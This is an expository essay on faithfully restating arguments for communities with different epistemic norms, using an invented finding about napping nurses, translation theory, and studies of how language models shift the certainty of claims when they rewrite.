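# How an AI assistant should translate arguments between communities with different epistemic norms

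## What epistemic norms are and how communities differ in them

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to rewrite texts for readers the author did not have in mind. A lawyer may want a medical finding restated so that a court can use it, or a preacher may want a religious argument restated so that a secular audience will follow it. The two groups may speak the same language but disagree about what counts as evidence, how sure a person should be before making a claim, and how to express uncertainty. A restatement that reads smoothly can therefore still change what the author claimed.

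The rules behind such disagreements are epistemic norms ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), which are a community's rules about what counts as evidence, when a member may assert a claim and how members show doubt. A journal referee who rejects a drug study because it lacks a control group is enforcing an epistemic norm, and so is a judge who stops a witness from repeating what a neighbour said. Writers rarely state these norms in the texts that follow them. A medical author who writes "was associated with" instead of "caused" does not explain the rule behind the choice because colleagues know it, although outsiders often don't.

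The source is the original text, and the rendering is the restated version. The source community is the group whose norms the author of the source followed, and the receiving community is the group that will read the rendering.

### Epistemic cultures

Epistemic norms can differ considerably even within natural science. Thomas Kuhn had already tied standards of evidence to particular scientific communities, and the sociologist Knorr Cetina extended the point to daily practice. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, she compared two experimental sciences by observing high-energy physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and molecular biologists at the bench. Researchers in both fields call their work empirical, but she concluded that the fields have different "epistemic cultures", meaning different ways of approaching the world and getting knowledge out of it.

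In collider physics, a measurement has to be interpreted before it counts as a result. Experimenters smash particles together and record the debris in a detector, where uninteresting events vastly outnumber interesting ones. During the search for the Z boson in the early 1980s, CERN's physicists kept fewer than one event in ten billion. They told Knorr Cetina that a number read off the detector means nothing by itself. To find the strength of the strong nuclear force, for instance, they count the events that produce a W boson (a short-lived particle) together with one jet of other particles, and divide by the number that produce a W boson and no jet. Then they simulate the same ratio, including the detector's effects, for a range of possible strengths. They report the strength at which the simulated ratio matches the measured one.

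Molecular biologists trust the hands-on experience they get from working with cells, bacteria and mice every day. When a reaction fails, they usually vary the procedure until some version works, whereas the physicists would investigate why it failed. Knorr Cetina calls the biologists' approach "blind variation", by analogy with mutation, and insists that it is no worse a method. The biologists argue that trying to understand every failure would soon run into the limits of what anyone knows about the organism. They add that a badly built DNA carrier that makes the wrong protein has to be rebuilt, because arithmetic cannot correct for it.

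The two sciences also handle uncertainty differently. In early 1991 the physicists had about 45 rival sets of functions describing how quarks and gluons are distributed inside the proton, and no way to tell which was right. They preferred to run the analysis with all of them and count the spread in the results as an error. Knorr Cetina remarks that molecular biologists and sociologists also have rival theories, but they argue and form camps over them and never use them to calculate an error. So when a physicist finds no long list of systematic errors in a biology paper, that doesn't mean the biologists were careless.

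*Epistemic Cultures* (Knorr Cetina, 1999) describes physics as it was practiced in the 1980s and early 1990s, and practice may have changed since. A bigger difficulty for anyone restating a text is that an epistemic culture includes more than norms. It also includes machines, schedules and manual skill, and some of it is never written down. Knorr Cetina points out that laboratory scientists rarely work with objects as they occur in nature, and instead work with images and traces of them. The molecular biologists she studied warned one another that people who had not been present at an experiment were likely to misread its results, and they preferred to visit a laboratory where a technique worked rather than learn it from a written protocol. An AI assistant is never present at the experiment, so it has only the text and whatever it has learned about the norms behind it.

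### Evidence, thresholds, doubt and authority

Epistemic norms differ more outside the laboratory, and the differences are easier to see if we separate four questions: which evidence a community accepts, how much of it a person needs before asserting something, how people show doubt, and who may speak with authority.

A US federal court first decides what evidence to exclude. The hearsay rule excludes most out-of-court statements offered as true, and it covers published studies. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a passage from a study normally reaches the jury through an expert witness. Lawyers may read the passage aloud, but jurors do not receive the study as an exhibit. Sunni Muslim scholars who assess hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, first ask who passed the report to whom. A gap in the chain of transmitters makes a report weak, however wise its content. A news reporter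 looks for a source with direct knowledge, preferably one willing to be named, and preferably a second source who confirms the account. On LessWrong, a discussion forum for people who call themselves rationalists, almost anything may count as evidence, including an anecdote, a betting price or a hunch, and each counts for as much as it ought to shift a reasonable person's estimate.

How much evidence a community requires before asserting a claim depends a good deal on whether it can wait. Particle physicists can, and by custom they do not announce a discovery until background processes alone would produce so strong a signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. A court has to decide each case on the evidence it has, and in most civil suits anything better than even odds is enough for the claimant. Newsrooms publish to a deadline and print corrections. For hadith scholars, the threshold also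 depends on how a report will be used. Many who would refuse to rest a legal ruling on a weak report still let a preacher cite it to encourage good deeds. On LessWrong, people can assert a claim on little evidence, provided that they say how confident they are.

Communities also differ in how they show doubt. Physicists give an error term, which one of them described to Knorr Cetina as "just a way to measure our ignorance". Hadith scholars grade a report as sound, good or weak, and a jurist may close an opinion with the words "God knows best". Reporters name their source, so that "police said" makes the police responsible for the claim and the newspaper responsible only for the quotation. LessWrong members often give a number. "90%" should mean that claims made with that much confidence turn out true nine times in ten, and "my model says" marks a conclusion as the writer's own inference.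 A civil verdict reads the same whether the jurors found the claim barely more likely than not or close to certain.

Authority may come from a credential, a position or first-hand experience. A federal judge decides whether a witness has the knowledge, skill, experience, training or education to count as an expert, and a witness who qualifies may give kinds of opinion that other witnesses may not. A traditional hadith scholar holds a licence to transmit a text, granted by a teacher who also held one. For a reporter covering a fire, the best source may be a bystander with no credentials. On LessWrong, a person's position carries no authority, at least in principle. Anybody may criticise a single step of anybody's argument without taking a side in the larger dispute, and people listen to those with a good record of predictions.

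How strict a community is on one of the four questions doesn't predict how strict it is on another, so it would be a mistake to rank these communities from strict to loose. The civil court is strict about what evidence it admits, but it requires only a modest margin to decide a case and doesn't state how sure it was. LessWrong is nearly the opposite. An assistant asked to make a text "more rigorous" for a court would need to know which of the four questions the user had in mind.

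Norms also vary within each of these categories. French criminal courts admit most kinds of evidence and leave the judges to weigh it, and LessWrong's members argue about what their norms are. Labels like "court" and "forum" therefore describe only roughly the readers a translation has to reach.

### Why people ask an assistant

Specialists such as science reporters, expert witnesses and hospital chaplains have long restated claims between communities with different epistemic norms. Most people who need a text restated have no such specialist available, but an AI assistant can do it in seconds. People are also getting used to handing their writing over to AI. Frequent users of AI at work report that they now spend less time searching and writing, according to the Gallup article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

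A very large number of people could ask an AI assistant to translate an argument. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which lists writing among the leading uses, along with practical guidance and searching for information. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) calls help with writing the most common use of language models, the systems on which such assistants run. About half of U.S. adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

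Writing comes up more often in work messages to AI than in other messages, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* for September 2026, which exclude the accounts that organisations run for their staff. About 55% of US workers use AI on the job, according to Census Bureau figures in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The figures also show 32% using it to write or draft text and 31% to interpret, translate or summarize information, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all workers or only of those who use AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sorted conversations by what the user took away from them. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that written deliverables made up about a third of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, with documents and reports alone making up 15%. Documents and reports made up 20% of work conversations.

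None of these figures measures how often people ask to have a claim restated for a community with different norms. The Census Bureau's "interpret, translate or summarize" category comes closest, but it must include much else. Chat logs are unlikely to settle the matter, because software that classifies messages in isolation can mislabel the task, as the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues explain in a survey of US workers. Dolan (2026) reports in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* that such software may label 15% of messages as editing, while workers asked about their own tasks describe much less editing. A scientist's request for help with formatting data, for example, might be labeled "editing" when the scientist was preparing a research report. The survey, with roughly 5,000 respondents in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, found adoption near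 60% for tasks such as report writing and interpreting information. Those tasks include rewriting a clinical abstract for a judge, but nobody has a good count of the people who do this.

Anthropic also rated how much each kind of output left to Claude's judgment. It rated translation near the bottom because the source text largely determines the answer. That is reasonable for translating a letter from Spanish into English, but the text determines much less when the receiving community has different rules of evidence.

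### A finding about nurses

The following sentence is invented, nurses and all, but it has the form of a finding from an ordinary medical abstract:

> Among 412 night-shift nurses followed for two years, those who napped before driving home reported fewer near-misses (rate ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.97), possibly because they had shorter commutes.

A near-miss is a crash that almost happened. A rate is the number of events divided by the observation time, and a rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. Suppose half of the nurses napped, so that each group has 206 nurses and two years of follow-up gives 412 nurse-years per group. If the nurses who did not nap reported 233 near-misses and those who napped reported 187, the rates are about 57 and 45 per 100 nurse-years. Dividing the nappers' rate by the other group's gives 0.80, so the nappers' rate is a fifth lower. You can't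 tell from the ratio alone how common near-misses were, since rates of 5 and 4 per 100 nurse-years would also give 0.80.

The ratio has an interval because another 412 nurses would have produced a somewhat different ratio by chance alone. For counts like these, statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (its typical chance variation) is roughly the square root of 1/187 + 1/233, or 0.098. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 0.80 by about 1.21, which gives 0.66 and 0.97. The calculation assumes that the near-misses were independent of one another. If a handful of bad drivers accounted for most of them, the interval should be wider.

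The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If researchers repeated the study many times and used this method each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. To say that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, one would also need a view of how plausible various effects were before the study began. Loosely, the data are compatible with a reduction of anything from 3% to 34%. A ratio of 1.00 would mean no difference, and since the interval stops just short of it, the result is statistically significant by the usual convention.

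All of this concerns chance in who was sampled, and is not relevant to the last clause of the sentence. If the nurses who napped also tended to live nearer the hospital, they drove fewer miles and might have had fewer near-misses even without the nap. The nurses also reported the near-misses themselves, and the interval doesn't account for faulty memory.

Three people now ask an assistant to restate the sentence. The first edits a union newsletter, whose readers will be deciding at seven in the morning whether to take a twenty-minute nap before they drive. The second is a lawyer in a case where a nurse is suing the hospital after crashing on the way home, and the court has to rule on that one drive. The third belongs to a forecasting forum and wants the probability that napping prevents near-misses. The sentence does contain a "95%", but that figure is not the probability the forecaster wants.

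## What a faithful rendering must keep and what it may change

The union editor, the lawyer and the forecaster need different texts, and good answers for the three of them might not share a single phrase. All three answers can still be faithful to the sentence about the nurses. A rendering is faithful if it keeps six things from the source:

- the proposition, which is what the source claims to be true
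- the strength of commitment, or how sure the author claims to be
- the scope, meaning the people, times and conditions that the claim covers
- the grounds, meaning the evidence or reasons that the author offers
- the kind of speech act, such as reporting, recommending or conjecturing
- the speaker, meaning the person or group whose claim it is

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished uttering a meaningful sentence from what a speaker does by uttering it. His examples of the latter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include asserting, warning, asking a question and giving an order. The same facts can be used for several such acts. "Nurses who napped reported fewer near-misses" is a report, and "nap before you drive" is advice. A nurse can accept the report but ignore the advice, perhaps because she has to get a child to school.

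The source of a claim is probably the easiest thing to lose in translation. If an assistant restates a finding without mentioning the study, readers may think the claim is the assistant's own or common knowledge.

Vocabulary, order, examples, length and register (how formal the text is) may all change. In *Principles of Correspondence*, the linguist Eugene Nida (1964) lets a Bible translator turn "white as snow" into "white as egret feathers" for people who have never seen snow. The comparison only conveys extreme whiteness, so feathers work as well as snow. But an example that serves as evidence must stay the same. If an assistant changed the 412 nurses to truck drivers because truck drivers read the newsletter, it would be reporting a study that never took place. New vocabulary can also introduce new claims. Nida objects to "mentally distressed" as a translation of "demon possessed" because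 it is an anachronism. It also replaces the ancient writer's explanation of the symptoms with a modern one.

### The situation test

A rendering fails if it rules out a situation that the source allows, or allows one that the source rules out. Checking for this doesn't require knowing which situation is the actual one. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a study of AI rewrites, Kaliutau (2026) looks for situations that the source allows and the rewrite rules out, and connects the idea to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion.

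Stalnaker published that account in 1978 and restates it in *Assertion Revisited*. On his view, a proposition divides possible situations into those in which it is true and those in which it is false. The people in a conversation take some things for granted, and the situations compatible with all of those things make up the "context set", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* explains. To assert a claim is to propose removing from the context set every situation in which it is false.

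The test follows in a few steps. Let S be the set of situations in which the source's claim is true, R the set in which the rendering's claim is true, and C the context set of some audience. An audience that accepts the source keeps only the situations that are in both C and S, written C ∩ S. An audience that accepts the rendering keeps C ∩ R. We want the two results to match whatever the audience took for granted beforehand, and they match for every C only if S and R are the same set. (If some situation were in S but not in R, an audience that thought it possible would keep it after reading the source and discard it after reading the rendering.) Two sets are the same when each contains the other, so the requirement is

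S ⊆ R and R ⊆ S.

The source and a faithful rendering entail each other. If the source doesn't entail the rendering, the rendering is too strong, because it rules out something the author left open. If the rendering doesn't entail the source, it is too weak.

One of Kaliutau's passages begins "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and concerns people who think they know how a zipper works. Suppose a rewrite changes "often" to "always", and suppose that people in fact make the mistake seven times in ten. The source allows that situation and the rewrite doesn't, so S ⊆ R fails. The entailment does hold in the other direction, since people who always make a mistake also make it often, provided that the occasion comes up often enough. The rewrite is therefore too strong without being too weak. If the source had "always" and the rewrite "often", the rewrite would be too weak, because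 it would let in the seven-in-ten case that the author had excluded. (A reader of "often" will usually gather that the author means "not always". Philosophers call that an implicature, and it is not part of what the sentence strictly claims.)

Another passage describes a speck of the mineral ringwoodite that holds "roughly 1.5 percent water by weight", and the altered version changes "roughly" to "exactly". "Roughly" has no sharp limits, but suppose that geologists would accept anything from 1.4 to 1.6. A true value of 1.49 would then fit the source but make the altered version false, so the altered version is again too strong. The test is less helpful near the limits, because nobody can say whether "roughly 1.5" allows 1.63. Even "between 1.4 and 1.6 percent" isn't quite a faithful rendering of "roughly 1.5 percent", because it adds sharp limits.

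The test handles some claims badly. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible situation and so rules nothing out, which means the test would count any theorem as a faithful rendering of any other. Stalnaker discusses a similar problem with the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Both are names for Venus, so the sentence could not have been false, yet it may tell someone something new. His solution is to include situations in which the words have different meanings, such as one in which people gave the two names to different heavenly bodies. This may be enough for the Venus sentence, but anyone restating a proof still has to compare its steps with the original's.

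Advice is also awkward because no situation makes "Nap before you drive" true or false. It helps to spell out who is speaking and that they are recommending something, because "the authors recommend napping" is false if the authors recommend nothing. Spelling out the grounds ("the authors base this on the nurses' own reports") helps in the same way. A check that looks only at the claim will miss the speaker, the act of recommending and the grounds unless they are spelled out. Kaliutau's checklist for AI judges covers factual propositions, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause, but doesn't mention who is speaking or whether the text is a report or advice.

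The derivation also compared the two texts for the same audience, whereas translation between communities involves two audiences that take different things for granted. Medical readers assume that a difference between two groups of nurses may have nothing to do with the nap. A juror may not assume this, and could read the same sentence as a finding about what naps do. In an example from Stalnaker, a traffic policeman tells a driver that his licence requires glasses. The driver replies "I've got contacts," meaning lenses, and the policeman thinks he means people he knows.

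An assistant should state what the author could leave unsaid. In *Function plus Loyalty*, the translation scholar Christiane Nord (2007) describes doing this for the Epistle of James, which many scholars had considered a string of unconnected remarks. Metaphors of conception and birth hold it together, but most modern readers don't know them as its first readers did. Nord and the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger therefore added linking phrases to their German version and put one added adjective in square brackets. Assumptions that the new audience rejects need more care. An assistant rendering a sermon for atheists should report that the preacher treats scripture as revealed, but it need not ask them to accept this.

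### Samesaying

Most renderings are a kind of indirect speech, in which "the study found that" is followed by the assistant's own words. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On Saying That* (1968) that a report such as "Galileo said that the earth moves" is really two utterances. The first is "Galileo said that", where "that" points to the second, "The earth moves". The report is true if some utterance of Galileo's makes him and the reporter "samesayers". The reporter doesn't need Galileo's Italian words, but does need words that are "the same in import here and now as his then and there".

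Repeating a speaker's words doesn't guarantee a faithful rendering. Davidson imagines a man who says there's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. When questioned, the man adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three of them for breakfast. At some point it becomes wrong to report that he said there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, and "orange" would be a better word. (Davidson, following W. V. Quine, thinks that several reports with different meanings may be equally correct.) So an assistant that copies a technical term from the source is also choosing a translation, and the choice can be wrong.

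Davidson's account doesn't tell us how to recognise samesayers, because it takes for granted the judgement that two utterances match. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes that samesaying is a matter of pragmatics (how people use language in context), not semantics. If so, a dictionary could not settle whether a rendering matches its source. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that Davidson's analysis misreports speakers because it can't adjust the tense of what they said. Restating old texts raises the same problem. If a 2015 paper states that no treatment exists, a rendering made today should state that none existed in 2015.

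Davidson's analysis also allows the original and the report to be different speech acts. If Jones asserted that Entebbe is equatorial, the reporter's second utterance must match the content of Jones's assertion but need not itself be an assertion. An assistant can therefore report a claim without endorsing it. But two people can also be samesayers about a proposition even if one of them offered it as a guess, so the list needs separate entries for strength and speech act.

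### Formal and dynamic equivalence

Bible translators have long argued about how far a translation may depart from the wording of its source. Nida distinguished formal equivalence from dynamic equivalence. A formal translation keeps close to the form of the source as well as its content. It may render nouns as nouns, use the same English word for a given Greek word throughout, and translate idioms literally with footnotes to explain them. A dynamic translation aims to put its readers in substantially the same relation to the message as the first readers. In Romans 16:16, Paul tells Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that this was a common greeting. J. B. Phillips's version instead has "a hearty handshake all around".

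For the nurses, a formal rendering would keep "rate ratio 0.80" and add a note explaining rate ratios, while a dynamic one would use "about a fifth lower". Both rule out the same situations, apart from a little rounding. Phillips's handshake changes the meaning more, because a congregation that shakes hands has obeyed his sentence but not the literal one. Nida still requires a dynamic translation to reflect the source's meaning and intent clearly, and he puts meaning ahead of style when the two conflict.

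Equivalent effect is an especially risky aim when translating arguments. Suppose a clinical paper convinced most of the physicians who read it, partly because they trust its methods. To convince jurors to the same degree, an assistant might have to substitute reasons that jurors trust more, and the rendering would no longer keep the author's grounds. The assistant should aim to help readers understand what the author claims and why, and leave them to decide whether they agree.

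The original effect may also be unknown. According to Bible Research, a website that criticises Nida's method, Matthew Arnold thought no one could tell how the *Iliad* had affected its first hearers, and he advised translators to consult scholars who knew Greek and had a feeling for poetry. This is less of a problem when the source community is alive, since one can ask a physician how physicians read an abstract.

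Nida quotes Arnold as saying that a translation should affect us as the original affected its first hearers, and notes that Arnold didn't translate that way. But Bible Research found that Arnold never wrote those words. Nida took the quotation from a secondary source, and in the closest passage, Arnold describes the view as other people's and then rejects it. Nida also misquotes Benjamin Jowett, the translator of Plato, as recommending a style that will interest the "learned reader", when Jowett wrote "unlearned".

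### Is faithfulness relative to a purpose?

A third position in translation theory is skopos theory (*skopos* is Greek for "purpose"). By the usual account, Hans Vermeer proposed it in 1978 and expanded it with Katharina Reiss in 1984, although *A tale of two Skopos theories* criticizes scholars for repeating this account uncritically. Vermeer held that the purpose of a translation determines how the translator should go about it. He regarded the source as an "offer of information" from which different translators may reasonably take different things.

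This suggests an objection to the list of six items. If a rendering is good or bad only for some purpose, perhaps no rendering is faithful in general. Nida mentions a storyteller among the San Blas people who only wants to amuse his listeners, and an ethnographer who translates the same story to show what San Blas personalities are like. It would be hard to say which features of the story a translation must keep without knowing which purpose it serves. Likewise, the newsletter's readers don't need the interval to two decimal places, though the forecaster does. Purpose even affects the situation test, because the difference between 1.49 and 1.5 percent may matter only to a geochemist.

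I'd put the concession this way: purpose decides which items matter and how precisely.

 The objection is right up to that point, but it doesn't follow that a translator may change an item without telling anyone.

Nord, who works within skopos theory, concedes that "the purpose justifies the procedures" can easily turn into "the end justifies the means", and quotes a critic's charge that the theory produces mercenaries. She answers with a principle she calls loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. Loyalty limits which purposes are acceptable, and it may oblige translators to reveal their purpose and justify their decisions. In John 1:5, for example, the Greek can mean either that the darkness failed to understand the light or that it failed to overcome it. Nord and Berger chose the second meaning because they thought lay readers were in no position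 to choose. By the situation test their version is too strong, since it excludes a reading that the source allows. Nord accepts such choices if the translator discloses and defends them, for instance in a footnote, which restores the excluded reading.

Disclosure matters because the person who asks for a rendering is often not the person who reads it. The judge may not know that the lawyer asked for a persuasive version. The newsletter item may reach a hospital safety committee that nobody had in mind. Replacing "often" with "always" also makes a claim stronger, whatever the purpose of the rendering. The purpose can make that difference unimportant, but readers can only agree that it is unimportant if they know about it.

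Nord goes further and holds that once translators have stated their purpose, critics can judge only whether the translation achieves it. That seems too generous. Translators might announce in a preface that they had made the author sound more confident throughout. Readers would then have no grounds to feel deceived, but the translation still wouldn't be faithful.

### Summary, explanation, adaptation and advocacy

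A one-word label is often enough to tell readers that a rendering leaves things out. Readers who know they are reading a summary don't expect it to include everything.

A summary may drop minor propositions and most of the grounds, but whatever remains should still follow from the source. Deleting words can add content. Without "possibly", a conjecture about commutes becomes an assertion, and without "night-shift", a finding about some nurses becomes a finding about nurses in general. A summary can therefore omit a claim, but any claim it keeps must retain its strength, scope, speech act and speaker.

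An explainer may leave out any claim they aren't explaining, and usually adds material, such as a definition of a rate ratio. Readers need to be able to tell the explainer's additions from the author's claims, especially if the explainer has also added a reason to believe the claim being explained.

An adaptation can drop almost anything from its source. For example, a poster based on a study might show a nurse asleep in a parked car, with the words "Twenty minutes could save your life". The poster keeps the study's subject but leaves out how strong the claim is, how far it applies, what supports it and who made it. It may be a good poster, but nobody should cite it as the study's finding.

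An advocate argues for a conclusion in her own voice. A lawyer citing a study may, as far as the rules of her profession allow, leave out grounds that hurt her client, press a tentative point harder than the researchers did, and turn a report into a demand. But she may not present the result as what the researchers said. Once she writes "the study found", she is rendering their argument, and the judge is entitled to expect her to do so faithfully.

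### The nurses, item by item

The sentence about the nurses contains all six items:

| Item | In the source | A rendering that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | nappers "reported fewer near-misses", at 0.80 times the rate of the others | "Nurses who napped reported fewer crashes." |
| Strength | no hedge on the difference in reports; "possibly" on the explanation | "Nurses who napped reported fewer near-misses because they had shorter commutes." |
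| Scope | 412 night-shift nurses, over two years, driving home | "Drivers who nap report fewer near-misses." |
| Grounds | two years of follow-up, the nurses' own reports, the ratio and its interval | "A randomised trial found fewer near-misses among nurses who napped." |
| Speech act | a report, then a conjecture | "Night-shift nurses should nap before driving home." |
| Speaker | the study's authors, who rely on the nurses for the near-misses | "As everyone knows, nurses who nap have fewer near-misses." |

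The word "reported" is part of the claim as well as the evidence for it. If the nurses who napped had as many near-misses as the others but forgot more of them, it could still be true that they reported fewer, but "had fewer near-misses" would be false.

The last clause is ambiguous. "Possibly because they had shorter commutes" could mean that the nappers did have shorter commutes, which may explain the difference. It could also mean that the shorter commutes are themselves a guess. If both groups lived equally far from the hospital, that would contradict only the first reading. The assistant should keep the ambiguity if it can, or else choose a reading and tell the user.

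For the newsletter, the assistant might write:

> In a two-year study of 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before driving home reported about a fifth fewer near-misses per nurse than those who didn't. The data fit a difference of anywhere from 3% to 34%. The researchers say shorter commutes might be the reason.

This rendering is longer than the source and uses none of its statistical terms. It keeps the ambiguity about the commutes, and it doesn't advise anyone to nap. It drops the "95%", so a reader can't tell how the researchers chose the limits of 3% and 34%. Few nurses will need that figure, but the lawyer's expert witness would, so the version for the court should include it.

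The lawyer's version also has to keep the finding's scope, a group of nurses over two years. The assistant may add that such a finding can't show what caused one particular crash. That explanation is useful, but it isn't in the original paper, and the lawyer should be able to see that the assistant added it.

The assistant can estimate the missing probability for the forecaster if it labels the estimate as its own and keeps it separate from the rendering.

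## How language models change the certainty and scope of claims when they rewrite

An assistant can make a claim too strong in at least three ways. It can make the claim more certain, for example by dropping "possibly", or widen its scope from night-shift nurses to drivers in general. It can also add causal force, which is how strongly a claim implies that one thing causes another. "Nurses who napped reported fewer near-misses" has no causal force because it only compares two groups, while "napping prevents near-misses" has a lot.

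Certainty, scope and causal force can change separately. "Napping may prevent near-misses" is causal but hedged, whereas the sentence about what the nurses reported makes a flat statement and isn't causal at all. An editor who checks only for missing hedges would therefore overlook a comparison that has turned into a cause. (A rewrite can also pull an opinionated text towards a neutral stance, but that is a change in which view the text supports.)

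### Certainty

The most detailed measurements of certainty come from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They study certainty distortion, which is a change in how confident a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. They suppose that any text x expresses some degree of certainty c(x) between 0 and 1. If x_o is the original and x_M is the model's version, the certainty difference is

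δ(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original. For a set D of N such pairs, the distortion rate is

CD(D) = (1/N) Σ 1[δ(x_o, x_M) ≠ 0]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. CD is simply the share of rewrites in which certainty changed. A slight change counts as much as a drastic one, and a rise in one text doesn't cancel a fall in another. The researchers also count the rises and the falls separately.

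The researchers estimate the difference in certainty between two texts directly, because c(x) can't be measured from the text itself. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives the texts labelled "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the original. It assesses how certain each one sounds, then chooses from a five-point scale running from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because the order of the texts can affect a model judge's choice, the researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the size of the difference, they use the milder answer. If the answers point in opposite directions, they count the pair as a tie. Older software scored each text separately, but it gave nearly all texts such high scores that it barely distinguished moderately certain texts from very certain ones.

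To check the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240. The raters often disagreed, perhaps partly because they read the same hedge differently. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers therefore compared the judge with average opinion, using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters rank the pairs and runs from −1 to 1. The judge's tau with average opinion was 0.47, while a typical rater's tau with the average of the other raters was 0.34. So the judge is a rough guide to the average reader's opinion, but a better one than a randomly chosen reader would be. Random mistakes by the judge would add false changes in both directions, raising the distortion rate without favouring upward changes, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates.

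The source texts were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, from the SPICED dataset, and 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. Half the X-ray sentences contained at least one marker of doubt, such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might type. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

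| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Every model changed the certainty of scientific sentences more than a third of the time, even when its only task was to paraphrase a single sentence. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray reports.

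A dataset full of tentative sentences could make models seem biased towards raising certainty, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. Belem and colleagues checked for this by comparing equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty source sentences. In the scientific set, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the confident scientific sentences. Lost hedges can't fully explain those changes, because confident sentences have few hedges to lose.

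Larger models did better in some families. On news rewriting, the share of rewrites that changed a claim's certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for the nano version (44.3%). Most models in the study tended to overstate, but about 31% of the full GPT-5.4's news rewrites lost certainty and only 15.1% gained it. An assistant running on that model would make scientists sound less sure than they were about twice as often as it made them sound surer.

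Journalists also change certainty. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences that people had written about the scientific findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because journalists have editorial goals and may know more about the study than one sentence reveals. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the finding and the news sentence had scored high for sharing the same information, which may have removed the journalists' worst distortions. They applied no such filter to the models' output.

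Models changed the certainty of claims less often in whole documents than in single sentences, but a larger share of the changes were increases. When models rewrote 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. For 800 full X-ray findings sections, the rate was 2% to 5%. These figures depend on an extra step in which the judge matches each claim in the source to one in the output. The researchers have not checked this step against human raters, as they did the judge's work on single sentences.

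### Repeated paraphrase

Texts often pass through several rewrites. A hospital's software may summarise a report, a lawyer's assistant may restate the summary, and a colleague may then ask for a shorter version. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

The first paraphrase caused nearly all of the distortion in the scientific sentences. In the X-ray sentences, however, the share with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models between the first paraphrase and the fifth, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

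One possible reason is that the X-ray sentences expressed more doubt to begin with. They contained 4.84 markers of certainty or doubt per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. If each paraphrase has some chance of weakening each marker, a text with many markers can keep drifting for longer. The researchers suggest this as a contributing factor but don't claim to have shown it. Whatever the reason, a low rate after one rewrite is weak evidence that the rate will stay low after four more, so when a user wants a second version, the assistant should start again from the source.

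### Clinical and legal text

Medical records are a hard test because doctors act on the hedges. A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but prescribe antibiotics for "pneumonia". For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark from 1,200 clinical documents. They marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" indicates the status of a medical condition, and sorted the phrases into five levels. Three models then either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient.

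With a plain instruction, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the conditions. Among those they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty for 34% to 46%, made about two in five definite, and added doubt to only about 2%. These rates are worse than any in the X-ray results above, but they measure something different. They cover more than hedges, since over a third of the marked phrases are denials like "no evidence of pneumonia". Software marked the phrases, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correctly marked.

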